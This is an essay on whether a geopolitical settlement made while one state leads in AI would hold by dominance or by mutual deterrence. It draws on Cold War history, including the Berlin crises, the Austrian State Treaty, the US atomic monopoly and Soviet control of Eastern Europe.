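# Would a settlement made under an AI lead rest on one side's dominance or on mutual deterrence?

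## What does it mean for a settlement to hold by dominance or by deterrence?

A settlement is a set of terms about territory, arms, rights or institutions that ends a conflict or fixes relations between powers, whether they have signed it or only accept it in practice. Some settlements collapse within a few years, while others last for decades, as did many of the terms that the victors of the Second World War fixed in haste in 1945. If states made a settlement while one of them was far ahead in artificial intelligence (AI), how long it lasted would depend a good deal on what kept it in place.

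Suppose two states sign a treaty that sets their border along a river, limits each side to 500 long-range missiles, and lets inspectors from either country visit the other's large data centres. They could sign the same text in two different situations. In the first, the states are evenly matched, and each knows that the other could destroy its cities no matter who struck first. In the second, one state is so far ahead in AI that it wrote the whole treaty alone, and its neighbour signed because refusing would have left it worse off.

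A revision is any change to a settlement's terms, whether by force, by threat or by agreement. Suppose one side wants to move the border twenty years after the settlement. Between the matched rivals, either side would have to persuade the other or risk ruin. Under the dictated treaty, the leader could move the border if it wanted to, but its neighbour would have to wait until the lead was gone, and after that perhaps nothing would stop it.

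### Why the question arises for AI

The main reason is speed. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) estimate that the amount of research AI systems can do grows at least 25-fold a year, compared with about 4% for human researchers. Once AI research effort matches human research effort, they expect a century's worth of technological progress in less than a decade. They illustrate this by imagining the twentieth century at ten times its real speed. The United Nations, the International Monetary Fund, the World Bank, NATO and the forerunner of the European Union would all be founded in under eight months, and the Cuban missile crisis would last 31 hours. Diplomats and parliaments would not speed up to match. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the missile crisis negotiations, thought a 24-hour deadline would have pushed the Americans into a much riskier course.

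A century of progress in a decade is a forecast, but AI has advanced fast enough to make it hard to dismiss. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, noted that within four years AI models went from barely writing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at the major AI companies. By September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he was calling on the industry to slow down, partly because progress had become drastically faster since about the summer.

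One side is also ahead while this happens. In a passage quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Amodei ranks China second only to the United States in AI capabilities and considers it the country most likely to overtake the United States. A small lead could grow if progress speeds up. If two countries' capabilities double every year and one country is six months behind, the leader stays about 1.4 times ahead. If the doubling time shrinks to a month, the same six-month lead becomes a factor of 64. MacAskill and Moorhouse describe this effect. *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), from Forethought, the research group that published their paper, concludes that one country or coalition would probably end up far more powerful than all the others. If that is right, states might have to settle very large matters within months, and one of them would have most of the bargaining power.

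### Four ways in which terms can hold

Under mutual deterrence, neither side tries to change the settlement by force, because the other could inflict unacceptable losses in return. Similarly, two petrol stations facing each other may both avoid cutting prices because each would match the other's cut and both would earn less. Between nuclear powers the threat is usually retaliation, and it depends on second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a first attack. Deterrence does not prevent changes that both sides want, just as the two stations could still agree to close on Sundays.

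A consent requirement is a rule or practical fact that prevents anyone from changing the terms of a settlement without a particular party's agreement. For example, if a couple own a house jointly, neither can sell it without the other's signature, even if one is richer and better at arguing. The reluctant owner can block the sale just by not signing, without making the threats that deterrence requires. The rule works because a court will enforce it. States have no such court above them, so a consent requirement between states has to rest on something else, such as a veto that the others still find worth respecting, or troops who already occupy the ground.

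One side has dominance when it can impose terms and keep them in force against the will of everyone else. For example, parents can set a six-year-old's bedtime, enforce it, and change it without asking the child, though perhaps only for another ten years.

Terms can also hold because they belong to an institution that its members prefer to keep. Clubs in an amateur football league complain about fixtures and referees, but a club that leaves has nobody to play. Even the strongest club, which could probably force the others to accept a schedule that favors it for one season, has reasons to leave the rules alone. In *After Victory*, a study of the orders that followed major wars, Ikenberry (2000) calls an order constitutional to the extent that its institutions "limit the returns to power", so that whoever is ahead cannot make a temporary advantage permanent.

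Ikenberry distinguishes constitutional orders from balance-of-power and hegemonic ones, which correspond roughly to deterrence and dominance. He also grants that none of the major postwar settlements fully fits his institutional model. Real settlements combine several supports. NATO, for instance, deters outside attack, admits new members only if every existing member agrees, has one member far stronger than the rest, and is an alliance that most of the others would be sorry to lose. It probably makes more sense to ask how much of such an arrangement would be left if one of these four supports were removed than to ask which one holds it together.

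### A test in two parts

We can test whether a settlement made under an AI lead rests on dominance or deterrence by asking who would try to change the terms if the stronger side lost its lead tomorrow, and what would stop them.

In the matched version of the river treaty, neither side has a lead to lose, so nothing changes, and retaliation still deters whichever side dislikes the terms. In the dictated version, the neighbour would probably reopen the border dispute as soon as the other side lost its lead, and perhaps nothing would stop it. But if the lead had lasted forty years, the neighbour's people might have built their towns on their own side of the river and lost interest in the far bank. Or the neighbour might have come to like the inspections, which also let it into the other side's data centres. In either case the treaty would survive the loss of the lead, and dominance would explain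 only how it began.

Whether a settlement holds depends on motives as well as obstacles. It can outlast the power that imposed it if no one strongly wants to overturn it, or if a new obstacle has since arisen to stop those who do. The origin of the terms doesn't determine whether either condition is met.

We can also apply the test to the leader and ask what stops it from changing the terms while its lead lasts. Under mutual deterrence, the weaker side's weapons stop it, at least from doing so by force. Under a consent requirement, it needs an agreement that it may not get. Under dominance, only the leader's own choice stops it, and its power is a poor guide to what it will choose. Monteiro's *Unrest Assured*, a 2011 article on American predominance after the Cold War, separates the strength of a sole great power from its strategy. Such a state may defend the existing borders, alignments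 and distribution of power, try to revise one of them in its own favour, or stop paying attention and let others revise them. The United States had overwhelming strength both in 1991, when it went to war to restore Kuwait's border, and in 2003, when it went to war to remove Iraq's government.

A settlement that rests on dominance alone can end because the leading side weakens or changes its mind. The change of mind could easily come sooner, since an election or a succession may be enough to cause it.

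### How far ahead is "ahead"?

People often discuss an AI lead without saying how large it is. In *The Race to What?*, a reply to Amodei, Bauschard (2026) asks which capabilities a country is supposed to lead on, by how much and for how long, and how a marginal edge in a frontier model turns into military domination when manufacturing, energy, minerals and alliances also count. The answers affect whether a settlement would rest on dominance or deterrence.

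In a unipolar system, one state is far stronger than any other, though it cannot necessarily dictate to all of them. *Unipolarity, State Behavior, and Systemic Consequences* (Ikenberry, Mastanduno and Wohlforth, 2009) defines such a system by material resources alone. One state's overall share of capabilities must clearly put it in a class of its own, and its lead must extend to every relevant category, including the economy, the armed forces and organisational competence. By their figures, the United States in 2006 produced more than a quarter of world output and made 46% of the world's military spending. They warn against inferring influence directly from such numbers.

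In Monteiro's account of a unipolar world, deterrence still works between the strongest state and some of the others. He defines a "major power" as any state with a plausible chance of avoiding defeat in an all-out defensive war, even against the strongest state in the system. This includes every nuclear-armed country, even North Korea. The United States could therefore overthrow Iraq's government but could not seriously consider doing the same to Russia's.

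A decisive strategic advantage is a much stronger condition. The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* for a lead, technological or other, that is "sufficient to enable" its holder "to achieve complete world domination", as Mateusz quotes him in an essay for the research group Convergence Analysis. Whether a lead is decisive depends on the rivals of the day. The EA Forum entry *Decisive strategic advantage* points out that a technology that would have conquered the world in the year 1000 might not be enough now. Domination may also require more than the ability to destroy. A state that can destroy its rivals but cannot stop them from destroying it in return does not have a decisive strategic advantage.

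Mateusz argues that being "merely much more powerful" falls well short of this, and cites the American wars in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq, all of which he counts as failures. He also cites North Sentinel, an island in the Bay of Bengal, where a few inhabitants with stone-age tools have driven off every attempt at contact. Neither comparison is conclusive. The invasion of Iraq did bring down Saddam Hussein, and nobody has much to gain from subduing the Sentinelese, as Mateusz more or less concedes. Still, the cases show that a huge lead in technology does not automatically give the stronger side control without more sacrifice than it is willing to make.

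Unipolarity can fall well short of a decisive strategic advantage. Mateusz imagines a United States that would certainly win a war against its rivals but with sizable losses, or one that has the stronger position in every negotiation but still has to compromise. In either case, the other side keeps some bargaining power. A settlement between such a leader and a nuclear-armed rival might favour the leader in nearly every article, but mutual deterrence would still protect whatever the rival had kept. Only a decisive strategic advantage would remove that protection, and whether AI could provide one is disputed.

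### Locking in terms and locking in power

Lock-in is a state of affairs that has become very hard to reverse, for whatever reason. In a settlement, the terms or the leader's power may become locked in, and locking in one does not guarantee locking in the other.

The extreme case of locked-in power is a singleton, which Bostrom's *What is a Singleton?* (2005) describes as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. A singleton can prevent any threat to its own supremacy, from inside or outside. The definition doesn't require it to keep any particular treaty in force, so it could redraw an agreed border every year.

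Forethought prefers a broad notion of lock-in that includes rulers who could change their views and alter society but never will. That may be a sound prediction about some rulers, but the other party to a settlement would be relying on a prediction that the ruler can falsify at any time. Forethought's own example shows that a ruler can keep power while the terms of its rule change greatly. If either the United States or China became the global hegemon, its way of governing might change dramatically over the years, and which country won could still shape the long-run future.

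Terms can also lock in without any leader. Military theorists speak of defence-dominance when holding territory is much easier and cheaper than conquering it (despite the name, it doesn't mean that one side rules the rest). Forethought suggests that if future technology strongly favoured defenders, even weak states could keep what they had, and the initial division of territory might last indefinitely because nobody could impose new borders.

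Under the dictated river treaty, a permanent lead would secure the leader's position, but the leader could still move the border whenever it chose. The neighbour would want a border that the leader could not move. Unless it acquired its own means of retaliation, it would have to hope for self-binding, in which a strong state takes steps to limit what it can later do with its power. A state with a decisive strategic advantage could easily promise such steps, but no other state could make it keep the promise.

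## What kept the line between East and West in place after 1945?

After 1945, the Soviet Union and the Western allies each had troops in Europe, and on several matters each could block a change by refusing to sign, so neither had to rely only on the other's promises. Many of the terms they had fixed in haste in 1945 lasted until 1990, and some are still in force. But the two sides came close to war over those terms more than once, and the arrangement that finally calmed Europe included terms that nobody had agreed in 1945. The case therefore does not show that a balance of power will preserve whatever settlement is already in place.

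### What the victors fixed in 1945

The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union drew occupation zones for Germany before they knew where their armies would meet, and later added a French zone. When the fighting stopped, American troops held much of Saxony and Thuringia, inside the planned Soviet zone. They withdrew in July 1945, as Western troops moved into Berlin. Berlin lay about 160 kilometres inside the Soviet zone, and the four powers divided it among themselves into sectors. They put very little in writing about how the Western garrisons would reach the city by land.

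Poland's western border was explicitly provisional. At the Potsdam conference in the summer of 1945, the three main Allies put most of the German lands east of the Oder and Neisse rivers under Polish administration and left the final border to a peace settlement, which took another 45 years. By then Poland had long ago expelled most of the Germans who had not already fled, and Poles had settled in their place.

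The victors also wrote a consent requirement into the United Nations Charter. Under Article 27, the Security Council cannot take a substantive decision if any of its five permanent members (China, France, the Soviet Union, Britain and the United States) votes against it. Under Article 108, two thirds of the UN's members can amend the Charter, but only if all five permanent members ratify the change, so each of the five can block an amendment that would remove its veto.

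Even so, the Charter has been amended. In 1963 the General Assembly voted to enlarge the Council from 11 seats to 15. France and the Soviet Union voted against, and the United States and Britain abstained, but all four ratified the amendment within two years. Blocking it would probably have annoyed dozens of newly independent states for little gain, since the new seats came without a veto.

### Three attempts at revision

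In June 1948 the Western powers introduced a new currency in their zones, a step towards a separate West German state. Stalin wanted to stop that state from forming or, failing that, get the Western powers out of Berlin. Soviet forces cut the roads, railways and canals to the city's western sectors, where about two million people lived. The garrisons there could not have held out for long against the Soviet army, but an attack on them would have meant war with the United States, then the only country with atomic bombs. Washington was also careful, and turned down a proposal from General Lucius Clay, the American commander in Germany, to send an armed convoy up the motorway to Berlin.

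American and British aircraft flew more than two million tons of supplies into West Berlin. The airlift left Stalin to decide whether to start shooting, and he chose not to. In May 1949 he lifted the blockade in return for little more than a meeting of foreign ministers, and the West German state was founded eleven days later. Historians disagree about how much the American bomb mattered. It didn't deter Stalin from starting the crisis, but it may have helped keep him from using force.

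In 1956 the West might have gained from a change to the line. Eisenhower's party had campaigned on the liberation of Eastern Europe, and that October Hungarians rose against their Soviet-backed government. A new government soon announced that Hungary would leave the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet military alliance. Soviet divisions were already in the country, and Hungary bordered no NATO member. On 26 October Eisenhower asked his National Security Council whether the Soviet leaders might start a world war if they were losing control of the region. The next day his Secretary of State, John Foster Dulles, said in a speech that the United States did not regard the countries of Eastern Europe as potential military allies. Soviet tanks crushed the uprising in November, and the Soviet Union vetoed a Security Council resolution against the invasion. The United States settled for a condemnation by the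 General Assembly and took in refugees.

The longest of the three confrontations began in 1958. NATO had decided the previous December to station nuclear-armed missiles in Europe under American control, and George and Smoke (1974) note in *The Berlin Deadline Crisis, 1958-1959* that some would soon be on German soil for the first time. On 10 November the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, denounced the "remilitarization" of West Germany. Later that month he gave the Western powers six months to turn West Berlin into a demilitarised "free city". If they refused, he would sign a separate peace treaty with East Germany and hand it control of the access routes.

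The deadline passed, but Khrushchev renewed the threat when he met President Kennedy in Vienna in June 1961. In *The Nuclear Revolution, Social Dissent, and the Evolution of Détente*, Wenger and Suri (2000) consider the Berlin crisis that followed more dangerous than the Cuban missile crisis a year later. Both leaders threatened war at Vienna without knowing whether the other was bluffing, and both had vital interests in Berlin, whereas Cuba was far from the Soviet Union. Khrushchev's ally East Germany was also in trouble, because its people were leaving through West Berlin in huge numbers.

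In August East Germany, with Soviet backing, closed the border inside the city and began to build the Berlin Wall. In October Soviet and American tanks faced each other across a checkpoint on the Friedrichstrasse until both sides pulled back. Khrushchev had stopped the exodus, but Western troops stayed in Berlin and kept their access to it. The Western powers put up with a wall through a city that all four powers were supposed to govern together.

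In all three cases, the power that got its way was acting on its own side of the line. The Western powers created a state in their zones, the Soviet Union kept Hungary, and East Germany walled in its own citizens. Neither side managed to change anything important across the line by force or threat. Mutual deterrence explains this reasonably well, at least in Berlin. It is less helpful in explaining why Khrushchev thought another attempt was worth the risk ten years after the first had failed.

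### Changes that needed everyone's agreement

Austria shows what could happen when every party with a say agreed. The same four powers occupied it after the war, with a zone each and a shared capital, and any of them could prolong the occupation by not signing a treaty. The Soviet Union had reasons to wait. It was taking oil from eastern Austria and running formerly German-owned factories there, and for a time it insisted on linking the country's future to a peace treaty with Germany.

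In early 1955 the Soviet leaders dropped that link, and in May the four occupiers and Austria signed the Austrian State Treaty. Austria promised never to unite with Germany and agreed to pay for the oilfields and factories. It had also promised Moscow that it would be neutral like Switzerland. All the occupation troops had left by late October. The Western powers gave up any prospect of bringing Austria into NATO, and the Soviet Union gave up its foothold there in return for a belt of neutral territory between West Germany and Italy, both NATO members. The settlement was reached without threats, but ending the whole occupation required the agreement of all four occupiers.

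When a decision requires every party's consent, disagreement leaves the default outcome in place. In occupied Germany, the joint Allied council could act only unanimously, so any one of the four powers could block a decision, and the council stopped working altogether when the Soviet representative walked out in March 1948. The same four powers occupied Austria, but from 1946 ordinary Austrian laws took effect after 31 days unless all four objected, so the Soviet Union could not block one alone. Of the two countries, only Austria kept a single government.

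The Western powers restored most of West Germany's sovereignty in 1955 but reserved their rights over Berlin, reunification and a final peace treaty. The Soviet Union claimed matching rights. So the two German states could not settle their own future without the four powers, and in 1990 all six governments negotiated the treaty that ended these rights. In return for Soviet consent, the united Germany confirmed that it would have no nuclear, biological or chemical weapons, capped its armed forces at 370,000, and accepted that no foreign troops or nuclear weapons would be stationed in the former East. Soviet power was failing by then, but the more than 300,000 Soviet troops still in East Germany gave the Soviet Union some leverage.

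In 1958 Khrushchev planned to hand the Soviet role in Berlin to East Germany, which would have left the Western powers with a legal claim against a state they refused to recognise. The Western powers kept their rights in the city because they seemed willing to fight for them. In Berlin, at least, the consent requirement depended on deterrence.

### Eighteen years to a settlement

The two sides nearly went to war over Berlin in 1961, which is odd if they had balanced each other since 1945. The historian Marc Trachtenberg says in *My Story* (2021) that he needed about twenty years to sort out this puzzle. The Soviet leaders might have liked a communist Western Europe and the Americans a democratic Eastern Europe, but neither wanted it enough to fight the other. Each could have run its own side of the line and left the other alone. Truman seemed ready to accept such an arrangement. In *History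 Teaches*, Trachtenberg quotes Truman's remark at Potsdam that there would be a "Slav Europe for a long time to come", which Truman did not think was so bad.

Trachtenberg argues that each side could do as it liked in its own half, with one exception. The Soviet Union would not give the Americans a free hand in western Germany, because a strong West Germany, especially one with nuclear weapons, might become a danger to it. The Soviets could conceivably have risked war to prevent that. In his 1999 book, *A Constructed Peace*, Trachtenberg argues that a relatively stable peace took shape only when the powers had resolved the German questions, above all the nuclear one.

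The 1945 terms could hardly have forbidden West Germany nuclear weapons. The Potsdam conference closed four days before the United States bombed Hiroshima, and West Germany did not yet exist.

The danger was real, and American policy contributed a good deal to it. In a review of Trachtenberg's essays, published in Jervis, Betts and colleagues (2012), *Roundtable, Volume IV, No. 1*, the political scientist Richard Betts credits him with showing that Eisenhower tried to ease the United States out of the main responsibility for defending Europe, and promoted the spread of nuclear weapons to do so. If American troops left, Western Europe would need another way to deter the Soviet Union. West Germany was the most exposed of the large allies, so it had an obvious claim to nuclear weapons of its own.

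On this reading, Khrushchev pressed on Berlin, where the West was weakest, because of what he feared might happen in West Germany. Trachtenberg took the idea from an earlier historian, Adam Ulam. He admits that Ulam offered little evidence for it, but thinks that later testimony from Oleg Troyanovsky, an aide to Khrushchev, strengthens the case for it. The timing of the NATO missile decision also fits. Historians have suggested other motives, including the loss of East Germany's workers and pressure from its leader, Walter Ulbricht, and these don't exclude one another.

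If fear of a nuclear West Germany drove Soviet policy, more deterrence could not have solved the problem. A threat of retaliation can stop a state from seizing territory, but it does much less to reassure a state that fears what its neighbour will be able to do in ten years. A bigger Western arsenal might have worried the Soviet Union more.

According to *The structure of great power politics, 1963–1975* (2010), a chapter by Trachtenberg, Kennedy wanted each superpower to respect the other's most basic interests. The United States would recognise the Soviet Union's special position in Eastern Europe and ensure that West Germany did not become a nuclear power. In exchange, the Soviet Union would accept the status quo in Central Europe, especially in Berlin. When the Soviet leaders understood this in mid-1961, they concluded that the Americans were making concessions out of fear of war, so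 they kept the Berlin crisis going to see what more they could get.

The mood changed only after the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962. Khrushchev had secretly put missiles in Cuba partly to make up for Soviet nuclear inferiority. According to a discussion on the scholarly forum H-Diplo/ISSF, Kennedy concluded that if the missiles stayed, he would soon face a worse crisis over Berlin, in which the burden of nuclear escalation would fall on him. No Soviet document confirms that Khrushchev connected the missiles to Berlin. Wenger and Suri find that both leaders believed they had almost lost control of events, and worked hard afterwards to reach an understanding.

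According to Wenger and Suri, the main terms of the settlement were in place by the summer of 1963. Khrushchev stopped contesting the division of Germany and promised no more threats over the Western garrisons in Berlin. Kennedy affirmed that West Germany would remain without nuclear weapons, inside NATO and under close American supervision. American troops would have to stay in Europe to protect the West Germans and to assure the Soviet Union that someone was controlling them. The Limited Test Ban Treaty, signed that August, served the same purpose. Kennedy's Secretary of State, Dean Rusk, told the French ambassador that Moscow might withhold nuclear help from China if the West withheld it from the Germans. France and China refused to sign the treaty.

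No single document contained this settlement, and much of it bound West Germany, which was not a superpower. At the time of the Moscow talks, Time's *Cold War* reported that West German leaders feared a deal would raise East Germany's standing and erode the hope of reunification. Kirkus Reviews' review of Trachtenberg's *A Constructed Peace* puts at least as much weight on relations among the main NATO countries as on those between the superpowers. Wenger and Suri likewise argue that the changing balance of power cannot explain the outcome alone. They also credit the United States for running its alliance by consensus where it could, and West Germany's growth into a strong democracy. Kennedy could promise a non-nuclear West Germany because the country depended on American protection, and perhaps also because it had good reasons to stay in the alliance.

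Even 1963 may be too early a date for the settlement. Stephen Schuker, another reviewer in the roundtable by Jervis and colleagues, calls what the powers achieved that year a partial resolution. The United States was still trying to create a NATO nuclear fleet with multinational crews, which, according to *The Long Shadow of the Past* (2024), would have given West Germany a limited say over Western nuclear forces. Moscow objected strongly, and between 1964 and 1966 the superpowers worked out an agreement that denied West Germany an independent nuclear capability, according to CNA's *Working with the Adversary* (2023). That agreement cleared the way for the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, which West Germany ratified only in 1975. Still, neither superpower threatened war over Berlin again after 1963.

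The balance of power helped keep the line in place by stopping either side from seizing what the other held. This gave them time to find out which terms the settlement lacked. Finding and agreeing on those terms took at least eighteen years, and in 1961 and 1962 the two sides came close to war.

### Was either side straining to change the terms?

Trachtenberg's puzzle arises only if both sides were ready to live with a divided Europe from the start, which his critics doubt. Jost Dülffer, also writing in the roundtable by Jervis and colleagues, points to a broad literature questioning whether Stalin wanted a divided Germany in 1945. Schuker thinks Truman knew too little about foreign affairs at the time for one remark at Potsdam to count as policy. Betts argues that Trachtenberg underrates ideology, since two governments that disagreed about how the whole world should live had no particular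 reason to put stability first. He adds that West Berlin, isolated inside East German territory, was bound to cause crises regardless of what happened with nuclear weapons. If the critics are right, there is less of a puzzle to explain, and deterrence did more to keep the line in place.

Mutual nuclear deterrence may also have come too late to explain why the line held at first. *Realism, detente, and nuclear weapons* (1990) traces nuclear deterrence to the widespread deployment of weapons and delivery systems during the 1960s. It cites the Soviet marshal Nikolai Ogarkov, who believed that as late as 1963 the United States could have disarmed the Soviet Union with a first strike. Ogarkov was writing in the 1980s to argue that his country must never fall behind again, so he had a reason to stress its earlier weakness. Some historians think that both sides could already retaliate by the late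 1950s. But if Ogarkov was even roughly right, the line held for most of two decades without a secure Soviet second-strike capability. The Soviet army, which could have overrun much of Western Europe, probably restrained the Americans in those years, as later did the chance that a few Soviet missiles or bombers would survive a first strike.

Nuclear weapons may not have been necessary to keep the peace. The political scientist John Mueller argued in 1988 that the memory of the Second World War and the superpowers' general satisfaction with its results would have been enough. He compared nuclear war to jumping from a fiftieth-floor window and conventional war to jumping from the fifth floor. The higher jump is worse, but people who are fairly content with life avoid both. The Soviet Union had lost about 27 million people, so its leaders already knew how destructive a war could be. Robert Jervis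 replied that nuclear war is different in kind, because the winner of an earlier war could hope to end up better off, whereas a nuclear war could destroy both sides within days.

War-weariness surely made both sides more careful, but it doesn't seem to be the full explanation. Between the wars, the memory of one terrible war restrained Britain and France much more than it restrained Hitler. And in 1961, two leaders who had both seen war at close hand still threatened each other with a much worse one.

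Satisfaction with the status quo is harder to dismiss, and the German case offers direct evidence of it. In a passage that Trachtenberg reproduces, Dulles told the National Security Council in February 1958 that neither the United States nor the Soviet Union could safely allow a unified Germany in the middle of Europe without some outside control. Although the United States was publicly committed to reunification, its Secretary of State privately preferred a divided Germany to a united one that nobody controlled.

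A deterred state and a contented one can look the same from outside, since neither attacks, but they should behave differently when the risk seems to fall. A deterred state will push further when it thinks the other side is losing its nerve, and stop when it meets resistance, as Khrushchev did over Berlin in 1961. A contented state may give up useful positions when nobody is forcing it to, as the Soviet Union did in Austria in 1955. Private records also help distinguish the two, if they date from the time and were not meant for the adversary. They show Eisenhower worrying about a world war over Hungary, and Dulles fairly comfortable with a divided Germany less than two years later. The same government could be deterred from revising one term of the settlement and content with another.

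The events of 1989 and 1990 are the best evidence that, whatever the superpowers felt about the division of Germany, millions of Germans had put up with it only because they had no choice. In 1989 the Soviet Union made clear that it would no longer use force to keep East Germany's government in power. The Berlin Wall opened that November, and East Germany ceased to exist within a year.

The Polish border, by contrast, stayed in place. Chancellor Helmut Kohl hesitated to confirm it in early 1990, partly because he feared losing the votes of families expelled from the east, and the four powers made its confirmation one of the conditions of unification. Their rights over Germany have since lapsed and the Soviet Union has collapsed, but no German government has tried to move the border back.

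## What did one side's dominance achieve in those same years?

While the two blocs faced each other across Germany, there were also three relationships in which one side was far stronger than the other, and dominance produced very different results in each. From July 1945 to August 1949 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs. Until 1989 the Soviet Union controlled most of Eastern Europe. The United States also led a group of democratic allies who could not have defended themselves without it.

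### Four years with the only bomb

According to American Foreign Relations' *Nuclear Strategy and Diplomacy*, President Truman expected the atomic monopoly to bring a great geopolitical advantage but did not foresee how angrily Stalin would react to it. In September 1945 his Secretary of State, James Byrnes, went to a meeting of foreign ministers in London, hoping that the bomb would make the Soviets easier to deal with. Vyacheslav Molotov, the Soviet foreign minister, asked Byrnes whether he had an atomic bomb in his pocket. Byrnes joked that he did, and would use it if Molotov kept stalling. Molotov laughed, and the conference ended without agreement.

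The bomb may have won the United States some concessions. In August 1945 Stalin dropped a demand to occupy part of northern Japan after Truman refused it, and the next year he withdrew his troops from Iran under American pressure. But it is hard to show that the bomb decided either case, and he gave up nothing important in Eastern Europe.

One reason is that the Americans had very few bombs. The stockpile held 2 in 1945, 9 in 1946, 13 in 1947, 50 in 1948 and 170 in 1949, according to declassified figures in the Department of Energy's *DOE Fact Stockpile 1993* (1993). In the spring of 1947, none was fully assembled. The Air Force had meanwhile shrunk from 230 groups to 55, and only two of those were operationally effective. The numbers were also very secret. The Federation of American Scientists' *U.S. Nuclear Stockpile Secrecy* (2010) recounts that in 1949 Senator Brien McMahon, the main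 author of the Atomic Energy Act, complained that only a few officials knew whether the country had five bombs, fifty or five hundred.

Even a larger stockpile might not have forced a surrender. In May 1949 a committee of American officers estimated that a planned attack on 70 Soviet cities would kill up to 2.7 million people and destroy 30 to 40% of Soviet industrial capacity. But they concluded that the attack would not by itself make the Soviet Union give in, or stop the Soviet army from advancing quickly into Western Europe.

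The Soviet Union relied mainly on the Red Army to offset the American bomb. The United States had cut its own forces from about 12 million people in 1945 to about 1.5 million in 1947, because voters wanted the soldiers home. Roberts (2001) remarks in *Pushing Restraint*, a review of Ikenberry's *After Victory*, that American primacy could not counter the Red Army's physical supremacy in Eastern Europe.

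Truman also disliked the weapon. On 21 July 1948, a few weeks into the Berlin blockade, his Secretary of Defense asked him to transfer the bombs from the civilian Atomic Energy Commission to the armed forces. *The Most Awful Responsibility* (Wellerstein, 2025) describes the meeting from the diary of the commission's chairman. Truman told the officers that "this isn't a military weapon", because it killed women and children, and two days later he turned the request down. For almost three years after Nagasaki, the government had no official policy on when it would use atomic bombs. The policy it adopted that September left the decision to the president. It also warned that the slightest Soviet doubt about American willingness to use the bomb might provoke an attack, although there was much doubt in the White House about using it.

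A secret 1943 agreement also barred the United States from using the bomb against anyone without Britain's consent, and Britain gave up that right only in January 1948. American planners still needed British airfields. Wellerstein notes that storing bombs in Britain would have saved ten days in an emergency.

### Trading the monopoly or using it

A state that expects to lose a monopoly can try to trade it for rules that will outlast it, or use it to stop others from catching up. The United States tried to negotiate such rules and debated using its monopoly to hold others back.

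In June 1946 the financier Bernard Baruch presented an American plan to the United Nations. An international authority would own or manage all dangerous atomic activities, starting with the uranium mines, and would inspect every country for secret work. No state could veto the punishment of a violator. The United States would give up its bombs only once the controls were working. The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed that states first ban the bomb and destroy all existing ones within three months, then discuss controls. He also insisted on keeping the veto. At the end of December the UN's atomic commission endorsed the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan went no further because the Soviet Union could block it in the Security Council.

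Either order of events would have required one side to take a large risk. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would have opened its territory and stopped its own programme while the Americans still had bombs. Even after destroying those bombs, only the Americans would have known how to build more. Under Gromyko's plan, the Americans would have given up their advantage in return for little more than a promise. Stalin had ordered a crash programme in August 1945 and might have rejected any plan that left him without a bomb. But it's telling that the American offer to give up the lead, which would have been generous if carried out, looked to the Soviets like a way of making that lead permanent.

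A preventive war is one that a side starts because it expects to be weaker later. General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, wrote soon after the war that a ruthlessly realistic United States would destroy any unfriendly country's capacity to make atomic weapons. The philosopher Bertrand Russell, who later campaigned for disarmament, wanted the West to threaten war if the Soviet Union refused international control.

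The government never adopted the idea. In April 1950 NSC-68, a major review of strategy, rejected it on the grounds that an attack might not force a surrender and that most Americans would find it repugnant. That September Truman rejected the idea in a broadcast, and the Air Force suspended the head of its Air War College for telling a reporter that he could destroy the Soviet bomb sites in a week.

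The American nuclear monopoly ended with the Soviet test of 29 August 1949. How soon another country would build a bomb was a question that drove much of American policy in those years, according to Asterisk's *How Long Until Armageddon?*. *The only completely safe course* (Fay, 2014) describes a series of intelligence estimates made before the test, and the official answer was wrong. In July 1949 the Central Intelligence Agency still considered mid-1953 the most likely date for a Soviet bomb, so the government thought it had four more years and had little reason to hurry.

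Later American leads in nuclear technology achieved little more. In *The History of the U.S. Nuclear Stockpile 1945-2013*, Norris (2013) lists the hydrogen bomb, smaller warheads, longer-range missiles and better accuracy, and finds that the Soviet Union matched each one before the United States could exploit its advantage.

### Which of these limits would an AI leader share?

An AI leader would probably not face the same shortage. Each atomic bomb needed its own uranium or plutonium, whereas a developer can copy a trained AI model as often as its computers allow. The leader would still need factories and time to turn its models' output into weapons, so these might be scarce.

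The rival's ability to hit back would restrain a country leading in AI more than it restrained Truman, at least at first. In 1948 the Soviet Union could threaten Western Europe but do little to American cities. Russia and China can now destroy those cities.

The domestic limits are harder to predict. Truman was reluctant to use the bomb in large part because of how many civilians it would kill. If AI let a state disable a rival's weapons or power grid with few deaths, its leaders might be less reluctant to attack. An elected government would still answer to voters and a legislature, but a dictatorship might not have to persuade anyone.

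Allies could ask the leader for terms, but only while it depended on them for something it could not quickly replace. Truman needed British airfields. The United States today relies on Taiwan to make its most advanced chips and on the Netherlands for the machines that make them.

A government with an AI lead would also have to guess how long the lead would last, and its guess could be too long or too short. If it expected to lose the lead within months, it might take steps in a crisis that Truman, who thought he had years, never felt pressed to take.

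### Terms enforced with tanks

The Soviet Union used its dominance much more freely. Its army had occupied most of Eastern Europe by 1945, and over the next three years local communists took full control there with Soviet backing. From then on, Moscow insisted above all that each country keep its communist party in charge and stay in the Soviet alliance.

On 16 June 1953, building workers in East Berlin went on strike over higher production quotas. By the next day the protests had spread to hundreds of towns, and crowds were demanding free elections. Soviet tanks cleared the streets, and at least 55 people died.

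In October 1956 Khrushchev flew to Warsaw to stop the Polish communists from choosing a leader he distrusted, Władysław Gomułka, while Soviet troops moved towards the city. He gave way after Gomułka assured him that Poland would stay in the alliance. Poland then abandoned most of its collective farms without provoking an invasion. But when Hungary tried to leave the alliance that autumn, Soviet troops killed about 2,500 Hungarians, and the new rulers later hanged the prime minister, Imre Nagy.

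Alexander Dubček, who became leader of the Czechoslovak party in January 1968, tried to learn from this. He ended censorship but promised to keep his country in the alliance and his party in power. In August at least 200,000 troops from the Soviet Union and its allies invaded anyway. Dubček had kept to the terms as he understood them, but under dominance the stronger side also decides what the terms mean. The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, then claimed a right to intervene wherever socialism was in danger.

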